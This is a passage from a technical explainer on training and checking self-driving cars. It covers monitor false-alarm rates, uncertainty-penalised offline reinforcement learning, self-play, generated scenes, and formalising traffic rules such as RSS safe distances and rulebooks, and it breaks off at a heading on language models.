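| False-alarm rate per second | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 1 in 28 hours | 49% |

Even at a rate of one false alarm in 100,000 seconds, about half the alarms are false. The table assumes that the monitor still detects 95% of hazards at the lower false-alarm rates, but a stricter threshold would normally miss more.

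If errors were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01³, or one in a million, and the monitor would still detect 0.95³, or 86%, of hazards that last through all three checks. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because a shadow that causes a false alarm in one image is likely to cause one in the next. Waiting for the third alarm also delays the response, and a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres between the first and third checks.

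Whether many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the car responds to them. If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as reacting unnecessarily, the car should react whenever the probability of a hazard is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. When the 1% monitor raises an alarm, the probability of a hazard is just below that. Slowing from 50 to 45 km/h does little harm, so a low threshold may be sensible, while hard braking in dense traffic needs a much higher one. The same choice arises for monitors that trigger a complete stop or a question to a remote operator.

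These calculations need a detection rate, which developers can measure only for hazards they thought to include in a test. A monitor that detects 95% of the sofas and lost tyres in a benchmark may detect all, some or none of the junctions where the traffic lights are out.

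## Training beyond the recorded data

Developers can use recorded driving data to build a simulator in which a policy practises situations that no driver recorded. The German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and Volkswagen tried this in a small joint project. They started from expert driving data, which usually cover only normal behaviour, and let the policy go beyond them by interacting with a learned dynamics model that predicts how the traffic scene changes after an action. Virtual sensors helped them account for uncertainty about the vehicle's current state. To keep the policy from straying too far, they used the dynamics model's uncertainty to penalise states unlike human behaviour. The project's public page gives no numerical results, so evidence for the approach has to come from other studies.

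### Practising inside a learned model

The general method has five steps:

1. Turn the recordings into triples of a traffic state, the driver's action and the state a moment later.
2. Train an ensemble of networks to predict the next state from the state and the action.
3. Start from a recorded state, let the policy choose an action, let the model predict the next state, and repeat this for several steps. Researchers call the resulting sequence a rollout.
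4. Give each step a reward, for example for making progress and keeping a distance, and subtract a penalty where the model is unsure.
5. Adjust the policy so that it collects more of this reward, and go back to step 3.

A cloned policy that drifts towards the lane marking was trained on few examples of how to steer back. When it trains in the model, it can drift, receive a lower reward and learn to correct itself, although no recorded driver was ever in that position. The model only has to predict how the car moves when the wheels turn, and recordings of ordinary steering contain plenty of information about that.

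The recordings contain less about how other people react to unusual behaviour. If the recorded drivers changed lanes only when the driver behind was willing to let them in, a model trained on the recordings may predict that the driver behind always makes room. A policy trained in this model would then get a high reward for cutting in anywhere. Reinforcement learning tends to find such errors because it searches for high rewards. Collecting more data with the policy would soon reveal the mistake, but offline reinforcement learning uses only a fixed set of recordings, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

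Prediction errors also compound over a rollout, much as steering errors do when a cloned policy drives. If a model makes ten predictions a second and each adds 0.1 m/s to the error in another car's speed, the car's predicted position is off by about half a metre after one second and by 4.7 metres after three. Short rollouts that start from recorded states reduce this problem, but they also limit how far the policy can get from the data.

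### The penalised reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues, in *MOPO*, gave the penalty a simple form in 2020:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, u is an estimate of the dynamics model's error there, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose manoeuvre A has a reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and manoeuvre B has a reward of 12 and an uncertainty of 3.

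| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 9.5 | 9 |
| λ = 0.5 | 9.75 | 10.5 |

The policy learns to prefer A at λ = 1 and B at λ = 0.5. The two are equal at λ = 0.8.

To calculate u, MOPO trains several networks, each of which outputs a bell curve for the next state and reward. It sets u to the largest standard deviation among these curves. Taking the largest instead of the average makes the method more cautious.

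The method has a mathematical guarantee if u meets a strict condition. For every state and action, u must be at least as large as the distance between the model's predicted distribution of next states and the true one. Let R(π) be the total reward that a policy π would earn in the real world, and U(π) the total of u along its rollouts in the model. With a suitable λ, the model's estimate of the total reward is wrong by at most λU(π). Subtracting λU(π) from the estimate therefore gives a value that the real total can't fall below. MOPO chooses the policy for which this value is highest. For any other policy π, the value is at least R(π) − 2λU(π), because the model may underestimate the reward by λU(π) and the penalty takes off the same amount again. This gives

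R(learned policy) ≥ R(π) − 2λU(π)

π can be the recorded drivers' own policy. Since the model learned from their driving, U should be small for that policy. If it earned 100 and λU were 3, the learned policy would earn at least 94. For a policy that often leaves the recorded situations, U is large and the guarantee is weak.

The theory also gives a value for λ. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and each step counts 99% as much as the one before, one choice of distance gives λ = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99. The value is so high because one wrong prediction can distort the estimate of everything that follows. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ.

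They also acknowledge that their practical u has no theoretical guarantee. Checking the condition would require knowing the true distribution, including for actions that nobody took, and the networks' standard deviations can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

The experiments used simulated robots. In one, the recordings showed an ant-like robot running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded attempt and 14 for a similar method without the penalty. In another, a cheetah-like robot had to jump, although in the recordings it had been rewarded only for running. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded attempt and 2,971 for the method without the penalty. But the practical version of MOPO can do much worse than behavioural cloning, which simply copies the recorded actions. On one set of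 benchmark recordings, MOPO scored 24 and behavioural cloning 112, on a scale where 100 is expert level.

### Which uncertainty to subtract

MOPO's u does not include disagreement among the ensemble's members, which is a useful warning sign. If two networks put a car at 20 m and 24 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, MOPO's u is 1 m. MOReL, a rival method from the same year, uses the largest difference between predictions, which is 4 m here. The standard deviation of the ensemble as a whole reflects both the networks' own standard deviations and their disagreement, and is √5, or about 2.2 m.

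*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) compared six penalties, again on simulated robots. It measured how well each penalty ranked the model's predictions by their actual error, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect ranking. One test used recordings of other policies, and the other used the states that policies reached when they exploited the model's errors, where a penalty matters most. The table shows the results for the cheetah-like robot.

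| Penalty | Value in the example | Correlation, other recordings | Correlation, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest standard deviation (MOPO) | 1 m | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Largest difference (MOReL) | 4 m | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 2.2 m | 0.82 | 0.61 |

The ensemble's standard deviation and its square, the variance, did best overall, by a small margin over the other two. Two more complicated penalties had correlations close to zero in some tests. On this robot, all three penalties in the table were clearly worse at ranking errors once a policy had exploited the model. On a second, hopping robot, they did about equally well in both tests.

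The penalties also tracked the model's error more closely than they tracked distance from the recorded data. When Lu and colleagues compared a prediction from the worst tenth to an ordinary one, the ensemble's standard deviation was higher for the worse prediction in about 90% of cases. When they compared a state from the tenth farthest from the recordings to an ordinary state, it was higher for the distant state in 79% of cases. Some distant states received a low penalty, often because the model predicted them correctly. In the DFKI–Volkswagen project, a penalty based on the model's uncertainty would therefore be only a rough measure of how far a state is from human behaviour.

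The researchers raised the average benchmark score from 34 to 49 by using the ensemble's standard deviation, rollouts of 20 steps instead of at most 5, and one rule for setting λ automatically. Longer rollouts worked because large errors tended to come in short bursts, which a good penalty can catch, and the model could recover afterwards. Tuning the settings separately for 12 tasks raised the score to 65, but the chosen λ ranged from 0.21 to 39. In the example with manoeuvres A and B, values in that range can favour either manoeuvre. Car developers cannot choose λ by trying values in traffic and counting crashes, so they would need another method.

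### The randomness of other drivers

Lu and colleagues note that research on these methods had covered only deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. In traffic, a driver who sees a car signalling may brake or speed up. A model that predicts only one next state averages the two and predicts that the driver will keep a steady speed.

*UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich et al., 2021) adds this randomness to the dynamics model through a hidden variable z. Different values of z might produce a driver who lets others in or one who closes the gap. The method draws many values and keeps each one fixed for a whole rollout, assuming that people do not change their driving style from moment to moment. An ensemble accounts for the epistemic uncertainty.

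UMBRELLA uses the model to plan during the drive instead of training a policy in it beforehand. A cloned policy with added noise proposes actions, the model predicts what follows, and the planner adds up the rewards. The planner then averages the action sequences, giving much more weight to those with high rewards. It carries out the first action of this average and plans again. A pessimistic version uses only the rollouts from the ensemble member that predicts the lowest total reward.

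The researchers tested the method on 45 minutes of recorded dense traffic from an American motorway and on an unprotected left turn in the simulator CARLA. For the left turn, they ran 30 scenarios with starting positions like those in training and 30 with new ones. A drive counted as a success if the car avoided collisions and, in CARLA, also reached its destination in time.

| Method | Motorway | Left turn, familiar starts | Left turn, new starts |
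|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same planner, one predicted future | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| UMBRELLA | 60% | 63% | 43% |
| UMBRELLA, pessimistic | 53% | 50% | 53% |

Modelling several futures more than doubled the success rate at the junction. The cloned policy always failed there because it never set off again after stopping. It was still good enough to propose actions for the planner. On the motorway, the earlier method MPUR had the highest success rate, at 70%. MPUR trains a policy in a model that includes both kinds of uncertainty, so it is closer than UMBRELLA to what DFKI and Volkswagen describe. Diehl and colleagues prefer planning because a developer can change the reward without retraining the policy.

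These success rates are far too low for a road vehicle, and part of the problem was the reward. All the planners in the motorway test collected more reward than the human drivers, whose recorded drives contained no collisions. The reward was higher for keeping away from other cars and staying in the middle of the lane. The humans kept away from other cars about as well as UMBRELLA did, but they kept to the middle of the lane much less consistently. A better dynamics model would not fix this mismatch, because it would only help the planner collect more of the same reward.

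### Staying close to a human expert

A policy can also be trained in an ordinary simulator, with a penalty for departing from what a human would do. Huang, Wu and Lv (2021), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, had a person drive through a simulated left turn and a roundabout. For each task and driving style, they trained five networks on 40 of these drives. Together, the networks output a bell curve of likely human actions. The policy received +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision, minus a penalty based on how far its actions diverged from this curve.

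Uncertainty has the opposite effect here from its effect in MOPO. Where the networks' predictions of human actions are uncertain, their combined curve is wide and the penalty for departing from its centre is small, so the policy can explore more freely. For example, if the policy's average action is 0.4 away from the expert's and its standard deviation is 0.2, the divergence is 2.0 when the expert curve also has a standard deviation of 0.2, but 0.8 when the expert curve's standard deviation is 0.4. This freedom is harmless in a simulator with its own rules of motion, where a bad action leads to a visible failure. In a learned dynamics model, it might allow the policy to exploit the model's errors.

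The table gives the share of 50 test drives that succeeded. "Policy uncertainty" means that one network estimated how much the human's actions varied. "Model uncertainty" adds the disagreement among the five networks.

| Training method | Left turn, assertive expert | Left turn, cautious expert | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 72% | 70% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 78% | 78% | 74% |
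| With expert, fixed uncertainty | 90% | 84% | 66% |
| With expert, policy uncertainty | 96% | 90% | 72% |
| With expert, policy and model uncertainty | 96% | 96% | 84% |

Estimating both uncertainties made no difference in the easiest task but gave the best result in the other two. In the roundabout, the expert penalty with a fixed uncertainty did worse than no expert. The gap between 72% and 84% is six drives out of 50, and Huang and colleagues tested only the best policy from training, so some of the gap may be luck. The amount of human data mattered at least as much. With 10 demonstrations instead of 40, the full method's success rate in the roundabout fell from 84% to 60%.

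### Correct but unusual manoeuvres

The main objection to penalising uncertainty is that it also discourages manoeuvres that are right but rare. Suppose a lorry has stopped just behind a bend. Braking in the lane leads to a collision, with a reward of −10 and an uncertainty of 0.5. Swerving onto the grass verge avoids the lorry, with a reward of 0, but few recorded drivers did this, so the uncertainty is 12. At λ = 1, the totals are −10.5 for braking and −12 for swerving, so the policy learns to brake and hit the lorry.

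UMBRELLA's pessimistic version showed a milder form of the problem. On the motorway, it changed lanes less often, and other cars trapped it more often and hit it from behind. Diehl and colleagues attribute this to its planning for the worst case. But the other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not brake for it, so the test probably exaggerated the risk of staying in the lane.

One option is to make the reward reflect how bad a collision is. With a collision penalty of 100 instead of 10, the policy swerves at any λ below about 8.7. This works because MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh. MOReL instead ends the rollout in a bad final state when uncertainty passes a threshold, so the policy earns no reward for driving safely after a brief swerve. Yu and colleagues argue that a soft penalty like MOPO's lets a policy take a few risky actions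 and then return to familiar states.

The comparison by Lu and colleagues supports another reply, that a manoeuvre can be unusual without being hard to predict. Few people drive onto an empty hard shoulder, but a model that has learned how the car responds to steering may predict the result well and assign a low penalty. A penalty that measured distance from human behaviour would be high. However, the model's penalty can also be low in a strange situation where the networks make the same mistake.

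Caution may also work better in new situations. At the left turn with new starting positions, the pessimistic planner succeeded in 16 of 30 scenarios, compared with 13 for the ordinary planner. With familiar positions, the ordinary planner had been ahead by 19 to 15. Differences of three or four scenarios are weak evidence, but they are in the expected direction.

The remaining objection concerns manoeuvres whose outcome the model cannot predict. The developers usually can't predict it either, so avoiding such manoeuvres is sensible unless every familiar option is worse. The outcome of driving onto the grass verge depends on whether the ground is firm, and changing λ provides no information about that. Better data would, but there are few recordings of cars on grass verges.

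### Generated driving scenes

Large generative simulators may fill such gaps. They learn from more video than any fleet has recorded, and produce images of scenes that react to the car's actions. Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026. The model builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive three-dimensional environments, and outputs both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control the simulation through the car's driving actions, the layout of roads, signals and road users, or a written description. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would record.

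The system supplements Waymo's own recordings with knowledge from general video about things the fleet has not encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. It also adds counterfactuals, such as whether the car could safely have driven on when it actually gave way. An engineer could also switch off the traffic signals at a thousand recorded junctions. But Waymo's announcement includes no measurement of how closely the generated scenes match real ones.

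*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (November 2026) describes a model that generates up to seven camera views and was trained on 12.6 million video clips. About 78,000 of these, or 0.6%, show collisions and other rare events. Some 37,000 of the rare-event clips came from simulators based on computer graphics, 29,000 from another video generator, and 12,000 from public footage. Reviewers removed inconsistent generated clips, but a clip that looks right to a reviewer can still contain wrong physics, which the new model would then learn.

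The most useful test compared the simulator with real cars. The Xiaomi team ran six versions of a driving policy in both and reports that the rankings matched for two kinds of error, dangerous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were 0.88 and 0.84, but with only six versions, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.24 to 0.99 and 0.09 to 0.98. An identical ranking would be unlikely to arise by chance, since six versions can be ordered in 720 ways, but the paper presents the two kinds of error as examples and gives no results for others.

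The team also trained a policy in the simulator with reinforcement learning. The reward function favored progress, comfort and staying on the road, and penalized collisions and a time to collision below 3 seconds. In 1,000 test scenes, the collision rate was 0.4%, compared with 1.2% for the better of two policies without this training. Progress along the route was almost unchanged, at 84.5% and 84.7%. The difference in collisions is about eight scenes, which is close to what chance could produce.

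These tests used scenes from the same world model. If the policy had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator, the flaw would probably have helped it in the tests too. The reward that *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* describes has no term for the model's uncertainty, so it lacks MOPO's protection against such exploitation. The simulator also receives information about other road users as an input and generates images to match, so realistic images do not show that the other drivers behave realistically.

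If the car hits a pedestrian in a generated scene, engineers can examine the failure and try to reproduce it on a test track, so the scene is useful even if some details are unrealistic. If the car passes safely, the result is evidence about real driving only to the extent that the simulator is accurate for that kind of scene. Developers can check that accuracy against recordings for late braking, but hardly at all for a tornado.

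Generated scenes also do not show how often a situation x occurs in use, which is q(x) in the average error. A good simulator can help estimate the other factor, error(x). If engineers generate 1,000 dark junctions and the car fails in 20, they can estimate error(x) at 2%, provided the scenes are realistic. They still need data from real roads to estimate q(x) and then the number of failures to expect in a year of service.

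### Self-play

In self-play, a policy learns by driving among copies of itself, so it needs no recordings of people. The other cars react to what it does, and the copies collide often early in training, which gives the policy many collisions to learn from. GIGAFLOW (2025) is the best-known example. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), GIGAFLOW trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. That is about five times the distance Waymo says its cars have driven without a human driver, which is nearly 200 million miles.

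GIGAFLOW varies the weights in the reward during training, because practising only with identical drivers would prepare the policy poorly. One copy of the policy may lose many points for harsh braking, while another loses few and drives more aggressively. Training therefore exposes the policy to a range of driving styles, although all the copies share a single network.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports a main result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road. The traffic was made up of the policy's own copies, so this figure shows that the copies have learned to drive safely with one another, but it does not estimate the crash rate among human drivers. A benchmark from May 2026 found that more self-play alone did not make policies safe among cars that follow a different traffic model.

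The result has also been hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to follow the same approach with the open software PufferDrive, with the long-term goal of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The policies performed worse than GIGAFLOW's, though varying the reward did produce the intended range of behaviour. The researchers had made major changes to the training process, so the shortfall does not show that GIGAFLOW's figures are wrong.

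Simulators fast enough for billions of kilometres usually leave out realistic camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) tries to close this gap with Gigapixel, a fast simulator that renders the view from each car. Training directly on images by trial and error would take too many attempts, so the researchers use a version of DAgger within self-play. They report that the policies drive robustly on real-world observations after the perception part is lightly adapted. The evidence comes from simulation and benchmarks of real-world data, not from tests in traffic.

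A harder problem is that safe driving depends partly on convention. Suppose copies of a policy meet at a junction where the traffic lights are out. They can avoid collisions by always letting the car on the right go first, or always the car on the left. Both habits earn the same reward in self-play, so chance can decide which one the policy learns. A car using that policy may then collide with a human driver who stopped first and expects to go first, even if it never collided with its copies.

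*SPACeR* (2025) treats this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It adds a reward for behaviour to which a large model of human driving assigns a high probability. This reward brings the recordings back into training through the model, including the habits of the people recorded. Developers may still have to write rules themselves for conventions that rarely appear in the recordings, such as who goes first when traffic signals are out.

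## Writing traffic rules and safe distances as formulas

Before a computer can check a traffic rule, someone has to replace the rule's words with quantities that a vehicle can measure. For example, "close" becomes a distance and "suddenly" becomes a braking rate. The formula must also specify when the rule applies, how quickly a driver has to comply and what the exceptions are. Lawmakers often leave such details open so that courts can judge each case on its circumstances, but an automated vehicle needs a value for each one while it is driving.

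### A German rule, from text to formula

Under section 4(1) of the StVO, Germany's road traffic regulations, drivers must generally stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely if it suddenly brakes. BGN, a German accident insurer for the food and hospitality trades, calls this wording rather unspecific. The rule gives no distance, braking rate or reaction time, and it doesn't list the exceptions that "generally" allows.

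Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turn this and other motorway rules into formulas in four steps:

1. Collect what statutes, international conventions, court decisions and legal commentaries contain on the subject.
2. Restate the rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it.
3. Define each term by measurable quantities. For example, car A is in front of car B if A's rear bumper is farther along the lane than B's front bumper.
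4. Combine the terms in temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for time, such as "always" and "at some point in the last three seconds".

For section 4(1), the result is roughly

always: (same lane AND in front AND no cut-in began in the last 3 s) ⇒ gap > safe distance

If another car cuts in, the automated car therefore has three seconds to restore the gap. The regulation mentions neither cut-ins nor a three-second limit. Haufe's *Sicherheitsabstand*, a legal reference text, says a driver is at fault only if the gap is too short for more than a moment, so an exception of this kind fits German practice. But the researchers chose the three seconds themselves and also had to define when a cut-in begins. The formula still lacks the most important number, the safe distance.

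### The safe distance in RSS

The best-known formula for this distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS starts from the "duty of care" in liability law, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others. It aims to ensure that a car never causes a collision, but does not promise that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop the others from hitting it.

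The formula assumes the worst case within set limits. The front car brakes as hard as b_f. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and accelerates at a until then. It then brakes at b_r or harder. A car that brakes steadily at b from speed v stops after v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). The minimum gap is the rear car's total stopping distance minus the front car's:

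d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m at its original speed, plus ½ × 3 × 0.5² ≈ 0.4 m because it is accelerating.
- It is now travelling at 21.5 m/s and needs 21.5²/8 ≈ 57.8 m to stop.
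- The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m.

The minimum gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m. If we change only the rear car's assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 38.5 m and the minimum gap falls by nearly half, to 23.9 m.

When the gap falls below d, the rear car has to respond within ρ and then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, a car that always does this never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to confirm that the cars don't collide.

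Courts use simpler formulas. According to Haufe, German courts have used a safe distance in metres equal to half the speedometer reading in km/h, or the distance a car covers in 1.5 seconds on a fast road. They consider a gap of less than 0.8 seconds dangerous. An Austrian decision published by JUSLINE requires a distance in metres of at least three tenths of the speed in km/h. Maierhofer and colleagues use a formula like the RSS one but without the acceleration. They assume a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking rates of 10 m/s² for the automated car and 10.5 m/s² for the car in front.

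| Basis | Gap at 72 km/h |
|---|---|
| RSS, own braking 4 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| Half the speedometer reading | 36 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 30 m |
| RSS, own braking 6 m/s² | 23.9 m |
| Austrian formula | 21.6 m |
| 0.8 seconds, dangerous in Germany | 16 m |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 7 m |

The largest gap is six times the smallest. A car 7 m behind another could satisfy the formula based on section 4(1) while keeping less than half the distance that German courts consider dangerous. A formula with the right logical structure can therefore still permit illegal driving if its parameters are wrong.

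### When the assumptions fail

The proof behind RSS no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than b_f. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that better tyres or brakes can make this possible, and that the car behind cannot detect them. A developer could choose a very high b_f to be safe, but in the extreme case the formula treats every car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example grows to 68 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and want regulators to set reasonable values.

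Slopes and road surfaces also change the minimum gap. On a 6% downhill slope, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 0.6 m/s², which raises the gap from 43 to 51 m. An icy hill requires a far larger one. A car that always allowed for the worst conditions would keep such large gaps that few people would want to use it.

Koopman and colleagues also found a case in which the original formula allows a collision. The proof compares where the two cars come to rest and assumes that the front car has the better brakes. Suppose the rear car has the better brakes: it travels at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s and a braking rate of 8 m/s², behind a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². If the rear car does not accelerate during its response time, the formula gives a minimum gap of 15 + 56.3 − 50 = 21.3 m. But by the time both cars had slowed to 6 m/s, the rear car would have gained 23.5 m,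 which is more than the gap, so the cars would already have collided. They added a second calculation for such cases.

They handle varying conditions by dividing the operational design domain into small regions, each with its own worst-case values. A car might assume braking of 6 m/s² on dry roads and 4 m/s² on wet ones, which gives the two distances calculated above. The proof then holds within each region, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the region correctly. If a virtual friction sensor misclassifies a wet road as dry, the car follows 19 m too closely and the proof no longer applies.

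### Signal temporal logic and robustness

The temporal logic in the German example gives a yes or no answer. Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, works directly with measured quantities such as distance and speed. It can also express by how much a drive satisfies or violates a rule, a number known as the robustness value. A few definitions are enough to calculate it:

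- For "the gap is at least 43.2 m", the value is the gap minus 43.2.
- For "always", it is the smallest value over the period, and for "at some point" the largest.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two values, and for "A or B" the larger.
- For "not A", the sign changes.

If a car measures gaps of 50, 46 and 41 m, the differences from the limit are 6.8, 2.8 and −2.2 m. The rule has to hold always, so the robustness value is −2.2 m, a violation. Time limits work the same way. Suppose a car cuts in, and the gaps over the next three seconds are 30, 36, 41 and 45 m. The rule "at some point within three seconds, the gap is at least 43.2 m" has a value of 1.8 m, so the automated car has recovered in time. (In practice, the limit would change with the speeds of both cars.)

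A positive value also shows how large the measurement errors can be without changing the verdict. If the value is 1.8 m, the car has kept the rule as long as every measured gap is off by less than 1.8 m. If the sensor can be off by 3 m, the verdict is uncertain.

The value depends only on the worst moment, so a gap that is 2.2 m too short counts the same whether it lasts a tenth of a second or a minute. Combining rules can also mix units. If a car is 2 m too close and 3 m/s too fast, the smaller value is −3, but comparing the two values is meaningless until someone decides how many metres are as bad as one metre per second.

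Because robustness is a number, developers can use it in training or to compare trajectories. Formulas can also describe tests. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) builds formulas for dangerous motorway scenarios from a common template and uses the RSS distance to define danger. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), language models draft the formulas.

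### Rules in order of priority

Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used for such conflicts. Each rule assigns a violation score to each possible outcome, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules. If the ranking is complete, the car compares outcomes on the highest-ranked rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties.

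One of their examples is a car that is going too fast to stop before an obstacle but could avoid it by crossing a double solid line. With invented scores, the choice looks like this:

| Rule, highest priority first | Brake in the lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Do not collide (impact speed) | 8 m/s | 0 |
| Do not cross the line (time across it) | 0 | 2 s |

Crossing the line is better on the higher-priority rule, so the car crosses. A planner that added the scores would make the same choice here. But if the impact speed were only 1 m/s, that planner would choose the collision, which would score 1 against 2 for crossing, while a planner using the rulebook would still cross the line.

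The result changes if there is an oncoming car in the other lane, because both options now end in a collision. If the rulebook gives avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault priority over avoiding other collisions, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. This ranking matches the idea of responsibility in RSS, but taken literally, it would make the car choose a fatal crash that is someone else's fault over a scraped door that is its own fault. Developers could rank harm to people above fault. A rulebook makes such a choice explicit but does not determine which ranking is right. Censi and colleagues would ideally leave the priorities to national regulation based on public debate.

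A strict ranking can also give tiny differences too much weight. If the top rule's score were the predicted probability of a collision, lowering that probability from 0.0011 to 0.0010 would justify breaking every lower-ranked rule. Developers can avoid this by setting the score to zero when the probability is below a threshold, or by giving two rules the same rank and adding their scores.

Rulebooks may leave some priorities open. For example, a rulebook may give neither keeping away from a parked obstacle nor staying inside the lane markings priority over the other. Developers can later rank the two rules, merge rules of equal rank or add new rules with the lowest priority, and Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses an earlier strict preference. A country could therefore add local rules to an international rulebook without rechecking all the existing preferences.

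*Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes defeasible deontic logic, another way to handle conflicts between rules. It represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and lets an exception override a general rule. This suits exceptions already in the law, while rulebooks also cover emergencies in which every option breaks a rule.

### Vague words

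RSS replaces "reasonable care" with numbers, but choosing those numbers still requires judging what is reasonable. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that the RSS rules have no legal basis because they do not come from national law. Regulators could adopt such numbers, as they did for cut-ins in UN Regulation No. 157.

Other vague terms are harder to replace with a threshold. Section 4(1) also forbids drivers from braking hard without a compelling reason when someone is behind them. In AG Pfaffenhofen (2022), a Bavarian local court had to decide whether a fox on the road was such a reason. It held that the braking must protect something at least as valuable as what the rule protects, and that a car is worth more than a fox.

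Maierhofer and colleagues' formula for this rule classifies braking harder than 2 m/s² as unnecessary if no vehicle is ahead. As printed, the formula has no term for people or animals, so it would also classify an emergency stop for a person on an otherwise empty motorway as unnecessary. A rulebook could represent the court's reasoning better by ranking a collision with a vehicle above a collision with a small animal. But it would need an entry for every kind of object, and a court might rank a dog differently.

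### Rules that people bend

When Maierhofer and colleagues applied their formulas to more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, 62.9% kept the safe distance, 77.9% kept to the speed limit and 36.6% obeyed every rule tested. The required distance can be much longer than the 7 m in the table. For example, a car at 35 m/s behind one at 25 m/s needs 42 m. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) scored 14.3 million data points on its own scale. Just over half of the drivers followed the distance rule strictly, and the average score was 0.87 out of 1.

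An automated car that obeys the rule exactly may therefore leave larger gaps than the drivers around it, making it easier for them to cut in. One counterargument is that a computer can react faster than a person and so needs a smaller gap. In the RSS example, shortening the response time from 1 s to 0.5 s would reduce the minimum gap from 63 to 43 m. For this reason, Maierhofer and colleagues expect that automated vehicles can obey the rules without disrupting traffic.

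Loosening the formula to match how people drive would be risky. Insufficient distance accounted for 30% of the driving errors recorded on German motorways in 2022 (6,971 of 23,190), according to UDV, the accident research body of Germany's insurers. It had replaced inappropriate speed as the main cause of accidents there.

### Police officers and dark signals

At junctions, Maierhofer and colleagues give each traffic sign a priority number for each direction, and the vehicle with the higher number has right of way. A stop sign has priority 1, a give-way sign 2 and a junction without signs 3. Going straight ahead on a priority road has priority 5. A traffic light can be red, yellow, green or inactive, and a driver should ignore an inactive one.

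At the junction with dark signals, a car on a German priority road may therefore continue without stopping, while Californian law requires it to stop first. A developer can write a formula for each place, but if the perception system reports the dark signal as green, either formula lets the car drive through, because the car is applying a correct rule to the wrong situation. RSS has the same weakness. If the true gap is 41 m but the sensor measures 46 m, the formula gives a margin of 2.8 m when the car is 2.2 m too close. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object, which helps unless the systems make the same mistake.

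The junction formulas leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, and they assume a clear view. Giving an officer's signals priority over the lights would take only one more line in a rulebook. It is much harder to recognise a police officer and to tell that a gesture means "go" and applies to this car. A neural network would probably have to do this, with few examples in its training data, and the rule would be only as reliable as that network.

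### Translating the law with language models

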